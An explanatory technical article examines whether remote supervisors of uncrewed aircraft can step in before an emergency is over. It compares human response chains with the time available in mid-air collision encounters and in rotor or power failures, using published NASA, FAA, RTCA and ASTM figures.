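# Can a remote supervisor step in before a flight emergency is over? Human response times and the time available

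## The remote supervisor's task and the time it has to fit

An uncrewed aircraft flies with no pilot on board. Uncrewed aircraft range from delivery drones weighing a few kilograms to cargo aeroplanes and air taxis carrying passengers. In some cases, a person on the ground flies the aircraft by hand over a radio link. In others, software flies the aircraft, and a supervisor on the ground oversees one or several of them and may step in when something goes wrong. Whether stepping in can help depends on how long the supervisor takes to notice, understand and act, and on how much time there is before no one can change the outcome.

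Supervised flight of this kind already exists on a small scale. Lacher (2025), in *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, collected the discussions of a NASA-convened working group from government and industry. He reported flights in limited areas under regulatory waivers or exemptions, usually with small drones in airspace where they seldom meet other aircraft. Companies are also planning larger aircraft, including a pilotless air taxi from Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, and uncrewed cargo aeroplanes from Reliable Robotics that use ordinary runways. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule, Part 108, for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. According to a summary by AirData, a software vendor, a "flight coordinator" would monitor flights in real time, several at once if need be, and intervene when necessary. The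 final text was still under federal review in early December 2026, as Ryan reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

### What the supervisor sees and can command

A supervisor works at a desk with screens. One ground station layout in NASA slides has a map, a list of the aircraft, charts and a panel of flight controls. Telemetry, the data an aircraft sends down, supplies position, height, speed, battery state and the health of the main systems. The software raises an alert when a value leaves its normal range or another aircraft comes too close. How best to show all this for a whole fleet is an open question. In a planning document on automated cargo flights, NASA asked whether a display of alerts and possible manoeuvres would still work with 10 or 50 aircraft. It also asked whether the remote pilot needs a pop-up picture centred on the aircraft in trouble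 or can manage with a single picture of the airspace.

A supervisor typically has only a few coarse commands, which tell an aircraft to hold (circle or hover where it is), take another route, land, or terminate the flight, which means coming down at once and accepting the loss of the aircraft. Wisk's *Putting the Human into Autonomous Flight with Human Oversight* gives the example of a supervisor who redirects an air taxi because its landing site has become unavailable. A heading in Wisk's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2022) describes the job as "adjusting mission intent". The supervisor changes the aircraft's goal, and the aircraft determines how to reach it.

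A pilot who flies a remote aircraft by hand has a stick or its equivalent, watches a camera picture or instruments, and constantly makes small corrections. When something breaks, that pilot is already looking at the right aircraft and has a hand on the control. A supervisor has neither advantage, and may not have a stick. Lacher notes that, depending on the design, the person in command may be unable to exert inner-loop control and may influence the flight path only through high-level guidance. Inner-loop control is the moment-to-moment steering that keeps an aircraft at the right attitude and speed.

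So a remote supervisor who steps in is usually choosing from a menu of commands rather than flying the aircraft directly, and the menu has to include a command that suits the emergency. If an aircraft can no longer keep itself level, an order to land elsewhere is useless however early it arrives. In *Wisk Aero’s latest ConOps*, Butterworth-Hayes found that an updated version of the company's plan still left the human's role as ultimate back-up unclear, and singled out handing over control in a crisis as a difficulty.

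Designers can also choose what the software does if the supervisor doesn't respond. The NASA slides describe three settings for software that has worked out a response. Under "auto", it acts and informs the operator. Under "veto", it presents a solution and carries it out unless the operator objects. Under "select", it offers several options and the operator picks one. A slow supervisor therefore delays the response under "select" but not under "veto", where human speed matters only if the supervisor has to stop a bad solution.

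### Awareness, the loop and the number of aircraft

To act well, the supervisor needs situation awareness. The standard definition comes from Mica Endsley's 1995 work, and *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) adopts it for drivers. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. When a battery temperature climbs, for example, the supervisor must read the number, work out that the battery is failing and the sensor is not simply faulty, and realise that the aircraft will not reach its destination. A supervisor who has only read the number may quickly send the wrong command.

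A person is out of the loop when he or she no longer follows the state of the automated system closely enough to act on it at once. Merat and colleagues trace the expression to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which described a computer directing the aircraft while the controller stayed out of the loop. For cars, they propose that a driver who controls the vehicle and monitors the situation is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. They treat these as parts of a continuum rather than separate states. They also stress that monitoring takes more than looking, because it requires some understanding of how the situation will develop.

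Applied to the ground station, this means that a supervisor without manual control can only be on the loop or out of it. The same paper sorts driving tasks by timescale, from steering and braking (milliseconds to seconds) through manoeuvres such as lane changes (seconds to minutes) to navigation (minutes to hours). Supervisors normally work on tasks that take minutes to hours, but some emergencies are over in seconds.

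Supervising more aircraft makes it harder to stay on the loop. In m:N operation, *m* supervisors are jointly responsible for a larger number, *N*, of aircraft; in 1:N operation, one supervisor is responsible for all of them. Lacher adds the condition that automation controls the trajectory and has authority over much of the flight, including decisions that affect safety. For one small-drone delivery project, the NASA slides give an initial goal of 1:4 and a long-term goal of 4:400, or a hundred aircraft per person. Nobody can follow a hundred flights closely, so at that ratio the supervisor is by design out of the loop for nearly all of them and has to get back into it for whichever one goes wrong.

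A contingency is an event outside the normal plan of the flight that calls for a different course of action, such as a storm on the route, a closed landing site, a failing motor or a broken control link (the radio or satellite connection that carries commands up and data down). Most contingencies are not emergencies. In *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff presented a typical one to a panel of pilots, a dispatcher and air traffic controllers. One remote pilot has three aircraft, one of which approaches a growing weather cell. If the workload gets too high, the pilot must hand a colleague either that aircraft or the other two. This is sensible when there are minutes to spare. Lacher likewise reports the idea of going back to one pilot per aircraft during an emergency. But the change takes time, because somebody has to be free and has to learn what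 is happening, and a short emergency may be over before then.

### The response chain

There are nine steps between the start of an emergency and its resolution by a supervisor. The table gives an invented average duration for each step in the following case. A delivery drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a construction crane that is missing from its map. Its camera can detect the crane from 600 metres away, 30 seconds before the drone would reach it. The software can stop the drone in time but, under a "select" arrangement, prompts the supervisor for a decision before the drone leaves the approved route.

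| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard detection | The camera software confirms an obstacle | 2 |
| Downlink | The alert travels to the ground station | 1 |
| Waiting for attention | The supervisor finishes something for another aircraft | 4 |
| Noticing | The supervisor sees the alert and finds the right drone | 2 |
| Understanding | The supervisor works out what is ahead and how near it is | 5 |
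| Deciding | The supervisor settles on "hold" | 2 |
| Entering the command | The supervisor selects the drone and confirms the order | 2 |
| Uplink | The order travels to the drone | 1 |
| Manoeuvre | The drone brakes to a hover | 6 |

The total is 25 seconds. The condition for success is a single inequality:

*detection + downlink + waiting + noticing + understanding + deciding + entry + uplink + manoeuvre ≤ time budget*

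The time budget runs from the start of the emergency to the point at which harm can no longer be avoided. Here it is 30 seconds, from when the crane comes within range of the camera to when the drone would hit the crane. The average response takes 5 seconds less than that.

Studies start and stop this clock at different points, which matters when comparing their numbers. Some start it at the first alert, which excludes the time for detection and downlink. If a study stops the clock at the last moment when a manoeuvre could still begin, its figure already excludes the time for the manoeuvre, which should not be subtracted again.

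The intervention deadline is the latest moment at which the supervisor can issue a command that still changes the outcome. It must leave enough of the budget for the uplink and the manoeuvre. The drone has a budget of 30 seconds, and the uplink takes 1 second and the manoeuvre 6, so the deadline falls 23 seconds after onset. The alert reaches the screen 3 seconds after onset, which leaves the supervisor 20 seconds to issue a command.

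Adding up the time for each step simplifies what happens in a real emergency. Steps can overlap, as when a supervisor starts to reach for "hold" while still working out what the alert means. They can also repeat. A supervisor who asks the aircraft for another camera view has to wait through the link delay twice more before deciding, once for the request and once for the image. If the control link fails, no command arrives, and the aircraft has to rely on its onboard systems.

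Designers can shorten some terms directly. The NASA slides describe a system of "plays", named after the set moves of American football, in which one quick command sets off a complex action that the operator would otherwise assemble step by step. This shortens entry and perhaps deciding, but does much less for waiting or understanding. The slides also include a plan for measuring m:N work, which lists datalink time, vehicle response time, start-up time and transition time among the quantities to collect, so this account is not alone in treating the human reaction as only one part of the delay.

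### Impossible, unreliable and feasible

Even if the average response takes 25 seconds of the 30 available, some responses can be too late. Suppose the same emergency happens ten times, and the human part of the chain, from waiting to entry, takes 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 22 and 28 seconds. The average is 15 seconds, as in the table, but the limit for this part is 20, so eight drones stop in time and two hit the crane.

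This is why the spread of response times matters as much as the mean. A quick response in one emergency does not make up for a slow one in another. Compare a second ground station, where the ten human responses all take between 15 and 19 seconds and average 17. Its average is two seconds slower than the first station's, but it loses no drones. Anyone who chose between the stations by their means would choose the worse one. A faster link would not solve the first station's problem either. With no transmission delay, the supervisor would have 22 seconds instead of 20, which is barely enough to save one of the two lost drones.

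Some responses are likely to take much longer than average. Every response takes some minimum time, because people need time to read and to move a hand, but there is no natural maximum. Slow steps also tend to occur together. A supervisor who is busy with another aircraft notices the alert late and then has more to catch up on, so understanding the situation takes longer too. The average total time is still the sum of the average times for each step, but slow responses are slower and more frequent than they would be if the steps varied independently.

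Three cases follow from the comparison between the budget and the whole range of responses.

- Intervention is **impossible** when even the fastest response is too late. If haze hides the crane until the drone is 300 metres away, the budget is 15 seconds. The machine's share of the chain takes 10 of them, the person has 5, and the quickest of the ten responses took 9.
- Intervention is **unreliable** when the average response fits but slow ones do not, as with the crane at 600 metres. Emergencies in which only unusually quick people succeed belong here too, at the bad end.
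- Intervention is **feasible** when the slow responses fit as well. If the camera picks out the crane at 1,200 metres, the budget is 60 seconds, the person has 50, and the slowest response of 28 is early enough.

The supervisor and the ground station are the same in all three emergencies, and only the time available differs. Whether remote supervision works therefore depends on the emergency.

Physics and the limits of human speed set the border between impossible and unreliable, so it is fairly fixed. The border between unreliable and feasible is partly a choice about how slow a response must still fit in the time available. That choice depends on how much harm a failure would do. One late response in twenty might be tolerable for an empty drone over farmland, but plainly not for an air taxi with four people inside. It also depends on how often the emergency occurs, because even rare slow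 responses will eventually happen in a large fleet.

Evidence on these times comes from calculations, experiments, models and accident reports. The time available can be calculated from speeds, heights and distances. If the machine's share of the response uses up all of that time, intervention is impossible, but the calculation cannot show that a person will be quick enough when some time remains. Experiments measure how long people take and how much they differ, but under conditions the experimenters chose and often with participants who expect something to happen. Models estimate how long an alert waits when one supervisor has many aircraft, and their accuracy depends on the alert rates and handling times put into them. Accident reports show the whole chain of events in a real emergency, but investigators mostly write about failures, so the reports cannot show how often supervisors step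 in and succeed.

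## Calculations of the time left before a mid-air collision

If two aircraft on a collision course keep flying straight, the time left is the distance between them divided by their closing speed, the speed at which that distance shrinks. A drone flying at 25 metres per second and a light aircraft flying at 60 metres per second head-on close at 85 metres per second, so they would collide 11.8 seconds after being one kilometre apart. A detect and avoid (DAA) system has to find the other aircraft, called the intruder, and then either show the supervisor how to keep away from it or carry out the manoeuvre itself. In this example, detection, any response by the supervisor and the manoeuvre must all fit into 11.8 seconds.

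### Closest approach

Most encounters are not head-on, and most aircraft that approach each other would miss anyway. DAA software therefore predicts the closest point of approach, where the distance between the two aircraft will be smallest if neither changes speed or direction. Hardy, Jack and Hoffler, in *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations*, set out the formulas. Let dx and dy be the intruder's horizontal position relative to the drone, and vx and vy its relative velocity. Then

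*t = −(dx·vx + dy·vy) / (vx² + vy²)*

*miss distance = √((dx + vx·t)² + (dy + vy·t)²)*

where *t* is the time to closest approach. A negative result means that the aircraft are already moving apart, and the software sets it to zero.

Suppose a drone flies north at 25 metres per second. A light aircraft starts 1,500 metres east and 1,000 metres north of the drone and flies west at 60 metres per second. Their relative speed is 65 metres per second, and they are closest after 27 seconds, when they are 346 metres apart. If they are at the same height, this is closer than the separation standards allow, even though they don't collide.

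A cruder measure, tau, is simply range divided by closing speed. It works badly for aircraft that fly almost side by side. An intruder 300 metres away and closing at 2 metres per second has a tau of 150 seconds, although a slight turn could bring it much closer within a few seconds. Collision avoidance systems on airliners use a corrected version, modified tau, and DAA standards have taken it over:

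*modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r × closing speed)*

Here *r* is the horizontal range and *D* is a protected distance. Modified tau is set to zero once the intruder is closer than *D*. For the head-on pair at 3 kilometres, plain tau is 35.3 seconds, and modified tau is 29.5 seconds if *D* is 4,000 feet.

### How far apart is "well clear"?

US flight rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft and to pass "well clear" of them, without specifying a distance. A pilot on board judges this by eye, but software needs numerical limits. RTCA, a US organisation that writes aviation standards, set these limits for larger uncrewed aircraft in a 2017 document called DO-365. As Hardy and colleagues quote the definition, an aircraft loses well clear when three conditions are met at once: modified tau is 35 seconds or less, the predicted horizontal miss distance is 4,000 feet or less, and the height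 difference is 450 feet or less. A briefing by NASA (2023) uses the same three values in its en-route definition.

For small drones, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (F3442, 2023) uses a cylinder with no time term. The standard covers aircraft up to 25 feet across that fly slower than 100 knots, in low airspace where they seldom meet crewed aircraft. The documentation for PX4, an open-source autopilot, gives the same distances in *Detect and Avoid*. ASTM's 2025 edition has replaced the 2023 text and keeps its limits on size and speed, but the distances here are from the 2023 edition.

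| Boundary | Horizontal | Vertical | Time term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-365, larger aircraft | 4,000 ft (1,219 m) | 450 ft (137 m) | 35 s |
| RTCA committee's choice for intruders that do not broadcast | 2,200 ft (671 m) | 450 ft (137 m) | none |
| ASTM F3442 (2023), small drones | 2,000 ft (610 m) | 250 ft (76 m) | none |
| Near mid-air collision | 500 ft (152 m) | 100 ft (30 m) | none |

The DO-365 volume is large because RTCA's committee wanted uncrewed aircraft to stay far enough from crewed aircraft not to set off TCAS resolution advisories. TCAS is a collision avoidance system carried by many crewed aircraft, and its resolution advisories are last-resort instructions to climb or descend. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a transponder, so the extra room serves no purpose for such intruders. Chen, Gill and colleagues tested four smaller definitions against the original in *Defining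 Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*. They simulated a million encounters for slower uncrewed aircraft with lightweight sensors and another million for the larger type. With perfect sensors, the slower aircraft had about the same risk of a near mid-air collision under all five definitions. The committee chose the 2,200-foot cylinder.

Losing well clear and nearly colliding have different deadlines, so a supervisor can be too late to keep the aircraft well clear and still be in time to prevent a collision.

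### Alert levels, and why alerts do not come earlier

DAA alerts count down to the loss of well clear rather than to the collision. In the Phase 1 configuration that NASA flew in 2016, described by Isaacson, Gong and colleagues (2016), in *Flight Test 4 JADEM Preliminary Results*, there are three:

- A preventive alert ("Traffic, Monitor") means that the present course is safe but the intruder needs watching.
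- A corrective alert ("Traffic, Avoid") comes up to 55 seconds before a predicted loss of well clear, or roughly 90 seconds before closest approach. The remote pilot should agree a manoeuvre with air traffic control.
- A warning alert ("Traffic, Maneuver Now") comes 25 seconds or less before the loss, roughly 60 seconds before closest approach. The pilot should act at once and tell the controller afterwards.

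The display also colours the aircraft's possible headings and heights yellow if they would lead to a loss of well clear in 25 to 55 seconds, and red if they would do so in 25 seconds or less. A TCAS resolution advisory ranks above all three alerts on aircraft that carry the system.

In one test flight, the pilot had instructions to ignore the DAA guidance and wait for the resolution advisory. The corrective alert appeared 89 seconds before closest approach, dropped back to preventive at 84 seconds and returned at 77. The warning followed at 59 seconds, the loss of well clear at 34 and the resolution advisory at 21. A supervisor who acted on the first corrective alert would have had more than four times as long as one who waited for the resolution advisory.

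Predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach, which limits how early the system should alert. If an aircraft at 60 metres per second starts an ordinary turn of 3 degrees per second, it is about 150 metres to the side of its predicted path after 10 seconds and about 850 metres after 25. Many of the conflicts that the software predicts a minute or two ahead would therefore never happen. Fern (2016), in *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*, describes the choice of threshold as a balance. Larger thresholds may help pilots to stay well clear, but they also cause unnecessary manoeuvres, which can disturb other traffic and the controller's plan.

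The size of this drawback depends on which threshold the designer enlarges. *Evaluating Alerting and Guidance Performance of a UAS Detect-And-Avoid System* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2016) reports 18 simulations with recorded traffic, which combined nine alert settings with two ways of predicting the drone's path. Changing the distance threshold had more effect than changing the time threshold. Greater distances gave longer notice and fewer missed alerts, but more false ones. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the definitions with a greater horizontal distance produced more alerts, while safety stayed about the same.

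ASTM distinguishes two kinds of unwanted alert. A false alert is caused by a fault or by something that isn't an aircraft, such as a bird. A nuisance alert is an unnecessary warning from a system that is working as designed. Better sensors should reduce false alerts, but they do much less to prevent nuisance alerts about an intruder that would have turned away anyway.

### A head-on encounter, worked through

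Take the drone and the light aircraft again, flying head-on at the same height, and let the drone detect the intruder at 1,000 metres. They will meet in 11.8 seconds. Suppose the drone escapes by climbing 30 metres, about the vertical limit of a near mid-air collision, and accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, or 2.45 metres per second squared. From *h = ½at²*, the climb takes

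*t = √(2 × 30 / 2.45) ≈ 4.9 seconds*

The command must therefore take effect within about 6.8 seconds of detection. If detection and link delay take 4 seconds, as in the crane example, the supervisor has 2.8 seconds to respond. The pilots in Fern's account averaged between 7.7 and 10.4 seconds to respond to warning alerts, so a supervisor is very unlikely to save this drone.

Even 6.8 seconds is generous, because a steady acceleration of this size leaves the drone climbing at 12 metres per second at the end, faster than many can manage. A drone with a maximum climb rate *v* accelerates until it reaches that rate and then climbs steadily, and the time becomes

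*t = h/v + v/(2a)*

Isaacson and colleagues give 1,000 feet per minute (5.1 metres per second) as an example setting for the climb rate. At that rate, the drone takes 6.9 seconds to climb the 30 metres. At half that rate it takes 12.3 seconds, which is too long to climb clear even if it starts at the instant of detection.

| Maximum climb rate | Time to climb 30 m | Latest start, detection at 1 km | Latest start, detection at 3 km |
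|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.9 s | 6.8 s | 30.3 s |
| 1,000 ft/min | 6.9 s | 4.8 s | 28.4 s |
| 500 ft/min | 12.3 s | already too late | 23.0 s |

At 3 kilometres, the aircraft are 35.3 seconds from colliding. The climb takes as long as before, so all the extra time is available for the response. Tripling the detection range multiplies the time before the climb must start by more than four if the climb rate is unlimited, and by almost six at 1,000 feet per minute. A slow human response therefore depends heavily on how far away the other aircraft is detected, and slightly better climb performance can't make up for a short detection range.

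There is even less time if the drone must stay outside ASTM's well-clear boundary, which requires it to be 250 feet above or below the intruder before the horizontal distance falls to 2,000 feet. At 1,000 feet per minute, that climb takes 16 seconds. If the intruder is detected at 3 kilometres, the two aircraft are 2,000 feet apart after 28.1 seconds, so the drone must start climbing within 12.1 seconds. If it is detected at 1 kilometre, they reach that distance after only 4.6 seconds, which is too soon for the drone to stay well clear by climbing.

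The drone could also turn. If it turned 90 degrees instantly with the intruder 1 kilometre away, it would miss by about 385 metres. At 7 degrees per second, the rate that Chen and colleagues assume for their slower aircraft, that turn would take 13 seconds, though part of it may be enough to avoid a collision. Hardy and colleagues calculated how early a larger uncrewed aircraft must begin a turn of 3 degrees per second to keep the full DO-365 separation from a head-on intruder at 170 knots. The shortest distance was 3.38 nautical miles (6.3 kilometres), for an aircraft flying at 59 knots, which had to start turning about 53 seconds before the two would have met. Slower aircraft needed more distance because they take longer to move aside, and faster ones because the gap closes sooner. For the 2,200-foot cylinder, NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations*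 (2019) gives 1.9 nautical miles (3.5 kilometres) as the range at which the manoeuvre must start.

In the head-on example, the two aircraft are no longer well clear, as DO-365 defines it, once they are 3.4 kilometres apart. The drone's sensor would need a range of 5.5 kilometres to give a full 25-second warning, and about 8 kilometres to give a full corrective alert. If the drone first detects the light aircraft at 3 kilometres, it is already inside the well-clear boundary, and the supervisor never sees a yellow alert.

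### Intruders that broadcast and intruders that do not

The distance at which an intruder can be detected depends largely on the equipment it carries. A cooperative intruder has a transponder, which answers radio interrogations, or ADS-B, which broadcasts its position. A non-cooperative intruder has neither, so the drone must detect it with its own radar, camera or microphones, or with sensors on the ground. Small aeroplanes, gliders and ultralights are often non-cooperative. ASTM assumes that small drones carry no transponder or ADS-B either, so a light aircraft's instruments won't warn its pilot about the drone, and avoiding the collision may be left entirely to the drone.

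In the NASA simulations that Rorie and Fern describe in *An Interoperability Concept for Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Systems*, aircraft detected cooperative traffic at 15 nautical miles and non-cooperative traffic at 8. At the closing speed in the head-on example, these ranges leave about five and a half minutes and about three minutes, respectively. Either is enough time for a supervisor who must first work out what is happening. But the 8-mile range represents that of a large radar, and Chen and colleagues note that many uncrewed aircraft are too small or too cheap to carry one.

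For smaller sensors, NASA (2020) tested pilots with simulated radar ranges from 3.0 down to 1.5 nautical miles. The pilots failed to stay well clear of other aircraft in about 3% of encounters at 2.5 miles, about 17% at 2.0 and about 72% at 1.5, because the alerts came too late at shorter ranges. According to a later briefing by NASA (2020), most of these failures followed warnings of less than 25 seconds, and 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 kilometres) was the shortest range that always gave at least 25 seconds of warning in the cases tested.

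Researchers chose all these ranges as settings for a simulator. They are requirements for a sensor, and its maker still has to demonstrate in flight that a particular radar or camera can detect a small aeroplane at these ranges, in haze or with hills behind it. A fair test would report how often the sensor detects the intruder by a given distance rather than the longest distance at which it ever did, since one late detection uses up the time available to respond in that encounter.

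A sensor's field of view also matters. ASSURE's *A18 Final Report* (2021), which covers simulations for the FAA, found that range and field of view had the greatest effect on staying well clear, while update rate and latency mattered less. The radar that Chen and colleagues simulated for larger aircraft covered 110 degrees to each side of the nose. The likelihood of a near mid-air collision with DAA, divided by the likelihood without it, was about five times as high for these aircraft as for the slower aircraft with an unrestricted view. The difference was mostly due to intruders that came from behind. Turning away from an intruder can also put it outside the radar's view. In NASA's tests with short-range radar, the average avoiding turn took the aircraft 99 degrees off course, which left the intruder close to the edge of the radar's view or beyond it. The pilot then had to choose a way back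 without knowing where the intruder was.

### Sensor error, late turns and second intruders

The worked example assumes exact positions, straight flight and a single intruder. Each assumption makes the answer too favourable.

Height is particularly hard for an onboard sensor to measure. At a range of 1 kilometre, an error of 2 degrees in the vertical angle makes the measured height wrong by 35 metres. That is more than the whole climb in the example, so the drone might climb into the intruder. Chen and colleagues allowed only horizontal manoeuvres for this reason. They simulated sensors without errors, and compared their result with an earlier study by MITRE, a US research organisation, that included sensor errors. For similar slow aircraft with the larger radar, the probability of a near mid-air collision with DAA was 15% of the probability without it in their simulation, and 22% in MITRE's.

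Intruders also change course. Chen and colleagues found a much higher risk in encounters where either aircraft had a planned manoeuvre in the last 30 seconds before closest approach than in those where neither did, whichever definition of well clear they used. A late turn can create a conflict when little time remains, however far away the sensor first detected the intruder. In some of these late-manoeuvre encounters, the guidance changed direction several times while the simulated pilot was still responding to the previous instruction, and the drone chased the aircraft it was meant to avoid.

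With several intruders, a manoeuvre that solves one conflict can cause another. The system that Isaacson and colleagues tested calculates the unsafe headings and heights for each intruder and displays them together, so each additional aircraft can leave fewer safe manoeuvres. Rorie and Fern built encounters in which a TCAS instruction to avoid one aircraft sent the drone towards a second, which TCAS could not detect because it had no transponder. In one version, obeying TCAS immediately set off a warning alert for the second aircraft. In another, the pilot had about 30 seconds more. The supervisor's deadline therefore depended not just on the time to the first collision but on a second conflict that did not exist until the drone began to climb or descend.

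Under ASTM's performance limits, the probability of a near mid-air collision with a DAA system in use may be up to 18% of what it would be without the system if the intruder broadcasts by ADS-B, and up to 30% if the intruder has only a transponder or neither. These limits account for normal sensor performance, link delays and expected pilot performance, but not for a failed control link or a pilot who does not respond.

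## Calculations of the time left after a power or control failure

In the head-on encounter, the time left depended mainly on how far away the drone could detect the other aircraft. After a motor or flight computer fails, the time left depends on height, speed and how much lift and control remain. An aeroplane at cruising height may have ten minutes, while a drone hovering at rooftop height may have two seconds.

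### Hover and the height-velocity diagram

Many eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, get lift from both rotors, which need power, and wings, which need forward speed. The FAA's *Type Certification—Powered-lift* (2025) distinguishes thrust-borne flight, which depends mainly on rotors or other powered lift, from wing-borne flight and from the semi-thrust-borne flight between them. In hover, which is thrust-borne, the wing produces no lift, so the aircraft starts to sink as soon as thrust falls below weight. The aircraft usually hovers close to the ground, to take off, land or lower a parcel.

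A helicopter that loses its engine can still land by autorotation. The pilot immediately lowers the collective, the lever that sets the angle of all the main rotor blades together. As the helicopter descends, air flowing up through the rotor keeps the blades turning. Just above the ground, the pilot raises the collective and uses the energy stored in the spinning blades to soften the landing. The FAA's *Helicopter Emergencies and Hazards* gives 23 seconds for a practice autorotation, and the quick, precise control inputs come in the last 5 seconds. It also reports that pilots in real power failures at cruise speed often did not make the first inputs in time, although they were on board with their hands on the controls.

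Autorotation does not work from every height and speed. US certification rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces in *Height-velocity envelope*, require the manufacturer to establish the combinations of height and forward speed from which a helicopter cannot land safely after a power failure. A height-velocity diagram shows pilots these combinations, and Kumar (2021), in *Understanding ‘The Dead Man’s Curve’*, calls the dangerous region the "avoid" area. A US Navy training text on the website Navy Flight Manuals explains its lower edge. From a very low hover, the pilot can come straight down and cushion the landing with the collective. A little higher, the rotor stalls if the pilot leaves the collective where it is, and the helicopter hits the ground too hard if the pilot lowers the collective. The helicopter is also too low to gain the forward speed that would slow its descent. From a high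 enough hover it can gain that speed, so the avoid area has an upper limit.

*Is Autorotation Necessary for Powered-Lift Aircraft?* (Shubert, 2025) explains that most eVTOL designs with several electric rotors control thrust by changing rotor speed or use light propellers, and neither kind can autorotate. The Air Current reports that winged eVTOLs can generally glide once the wing is carrying them, but very few can autorotate. A winged eVTOL that loses all power in hover would have to dive until it is fast enough for the wing to carry it. If that takes 30 metres per second, the aircraft must fall at least 46 metres, even without air resistance, and then needs more height to level out. A parachute is another last resort, but it has very little time to open below about 100 metres, according to New Atlas.

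### Falling with no thrust, or too little

An aircraft that loses all thrust in hover falls a distance *h = ½gt²* in time *t*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The fall therefore takes

*t = √(2h/g)*

If the rotors still produce a fraction *k* of the thrust needed to carry the weight, the downward acceleration is only *(1 − k)g*, and the time becomes

*t = √(2h / ((1 − k)g))*

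The table gives the time to reach the ground and the speed on arrival.

| Height | No thrust | Thrust at 50% of weight | Thrust at 90% of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 1.7 s, 17.2 m/s | 2.5 s, 12.1 m/s | 5.5 s, 5.4 m/s |
| 30 m | 2.5 s, 24.3 m/s | 3.5 s, 17.2 m/s | 7.8 s, 7.7 m/s |
| 100 m | 4.5 s, 44.3 m/s | 6.4 s, 31.3 m/s | 14.3 s, 14.0 m/s |

Without air resistance, the time a drone takes to fall grows with the square root of its height, so four times the height gives only twice the time. Air resistance adds more time to longer falls. A drone that cannot fall faster than 20 metres per second takes 6.4 seconds to fall from 100 metres instead of 4.5, but only 2.8 seconds from 30 metres instead of 2.5.

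A drone that loses a tenth of the thrust it needs takes 7.8 seconds to fall 30 metres, three times as long as in free fall, but it still hits the ground at 7.7 metres per second, as fast as if dropped from 3 metres. For a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) with one weakened motor, *Fault-Geometry-Aware Control Allocation for Emergency Quadrotor Landing under Single-Motor Loss of Effectiveness* (2026) sets the maximum speed for a safe touchdown at 0.35 metres per second, with further limits on tilt, rotation and sideways movement.

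Thrust may also fall further on the way down. A helicopter that descends nearly vertically under power at 300 feet per minute (1.5 metres per second) or more can sink into its own downwash, where the rotor wastes most of its power circulating air. The FAA handbook calls this vortex ring state. The drone in the example passes that speed after 1.6 seconds. The threshold for a small drone will differ, but assuming that thrust stays at 90% is favourable.

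Suppose a fifth of this drone's weight is a parcel that the supervisor can order it to drop. Without the parcel, thrust exceeds weight and the drone slows down. If the failure happens at 30 metres, the drone must release the parcel within 5.8 seconds to stop before it reaches the ground. If detection and link delay again take 4 seconds, the supervisor has 1.8 seconds to respond, far less than the remote pilots in Fern's account needed on average. The supervisor would almost certainly be too late, though software on the drone could drop the parcel in time.

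### Losing balance

An aircraft with plenty of thrust will still crash if the thrust points the wrong way. A multirotor does not stay level by itself, so its flight computer constantly adjusts the motors. If this control fails and the motion is unstable, any small tilt *x* grows at a rate proportional to its size:

*dx/dt = x/T, so x(t) = x₀ exp(t/T)*

Here *x₀* is the tilt at the start and *T* is the time in which the tilt grows about 2.7-fold. If *T* is 1 second, the tilt grows about 150-fold during a human delay of 5 seconds, so a tilt of 0.2 degrees becomes 30 degrees. By 26 degrees, only 90% of the thrust points upwards, so a drone with just enough thrust to hover also falls. The formula is accurate only for small tilts, but by the time the tilt is too large for it, the supervisor is already too late to step in.

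The time to reach a given tilt is *T* multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of that tilt to the initial tilt. If *T* is 1 second, a tilt of half a degree takes 4.1 seconds to reach 30 degrees. Halving the initial tilt adds only 0.7 seconds, so keeping the aircraft steadier beforehand helps little. *T* matters far more. In a 5-second delay, the disturbance grows about 22,000-fold if *T* is half a second, but less than threefold if *T* is 5 seconds.

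One second is only an illustrative figure, and a stopped motor can upset an aircraft even faster because it immediately creates a large imbalance. Hartman, Altamirano and Suh (2025), in *Flight Dynamics and Control Analysis for Motor Sizing and Failure Accommodation*, give the weight and inertia of a NASA air taxi concept with eight lifting rotors and a separate propeller for forward flight. It weighs 6,650 pounds (3 tonnes), so each rotor carries about 830 pounds in hover. If a rotor 15 feet from the centreline (an assumed distance) stops, the aircraft begins to roll with an acceleration of about 65 degrees per second squared. Without a correction, it tilts 30 degrees in about one second. A drone with the same proportions but a tenth of the length would take about 0.3 seconds. In the crane example, the radio signals alone took 2 seconds to travel down and back up. A remote supervisor therefore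 cannot intervene during this initial upset, and the flight computer has to restore the balance.

The computer has to control total thrust, roll, pitch and yaw (rotation about the vertical axis) together, and whether it can do so depends on the rotor layout.

- **Four rotors.** Two turn clockwise and two anticlockwise, so that their twisting effects on the body cancel. If one stops, the one opposite has to slow almost to nothing to prevent a flip. The other two turn the same way, so the whole aircraft spins. *Path Planning and Controlled Crash Landing of a Quadcopter* (2018) accordingly defines hovering after such a failure as holding height while rotating steadily about a fixed axis.
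- **Six rotors, with neighbours turning in opposite directions.** The aircraft can balance without spinning only if the rotor opposite the dead one stops too. Each of the remaining four must carry half as much again as before. There are also disturbances that the aircraft cannot correct, because its propellers push only upwards.
- **Eight rotors.** The other seven can usually balance the aircraft, provided that they have enough spare thrust. If the rotors sit in pairs on four arms, the second rotor on the damaged arm still pushes in the right place.

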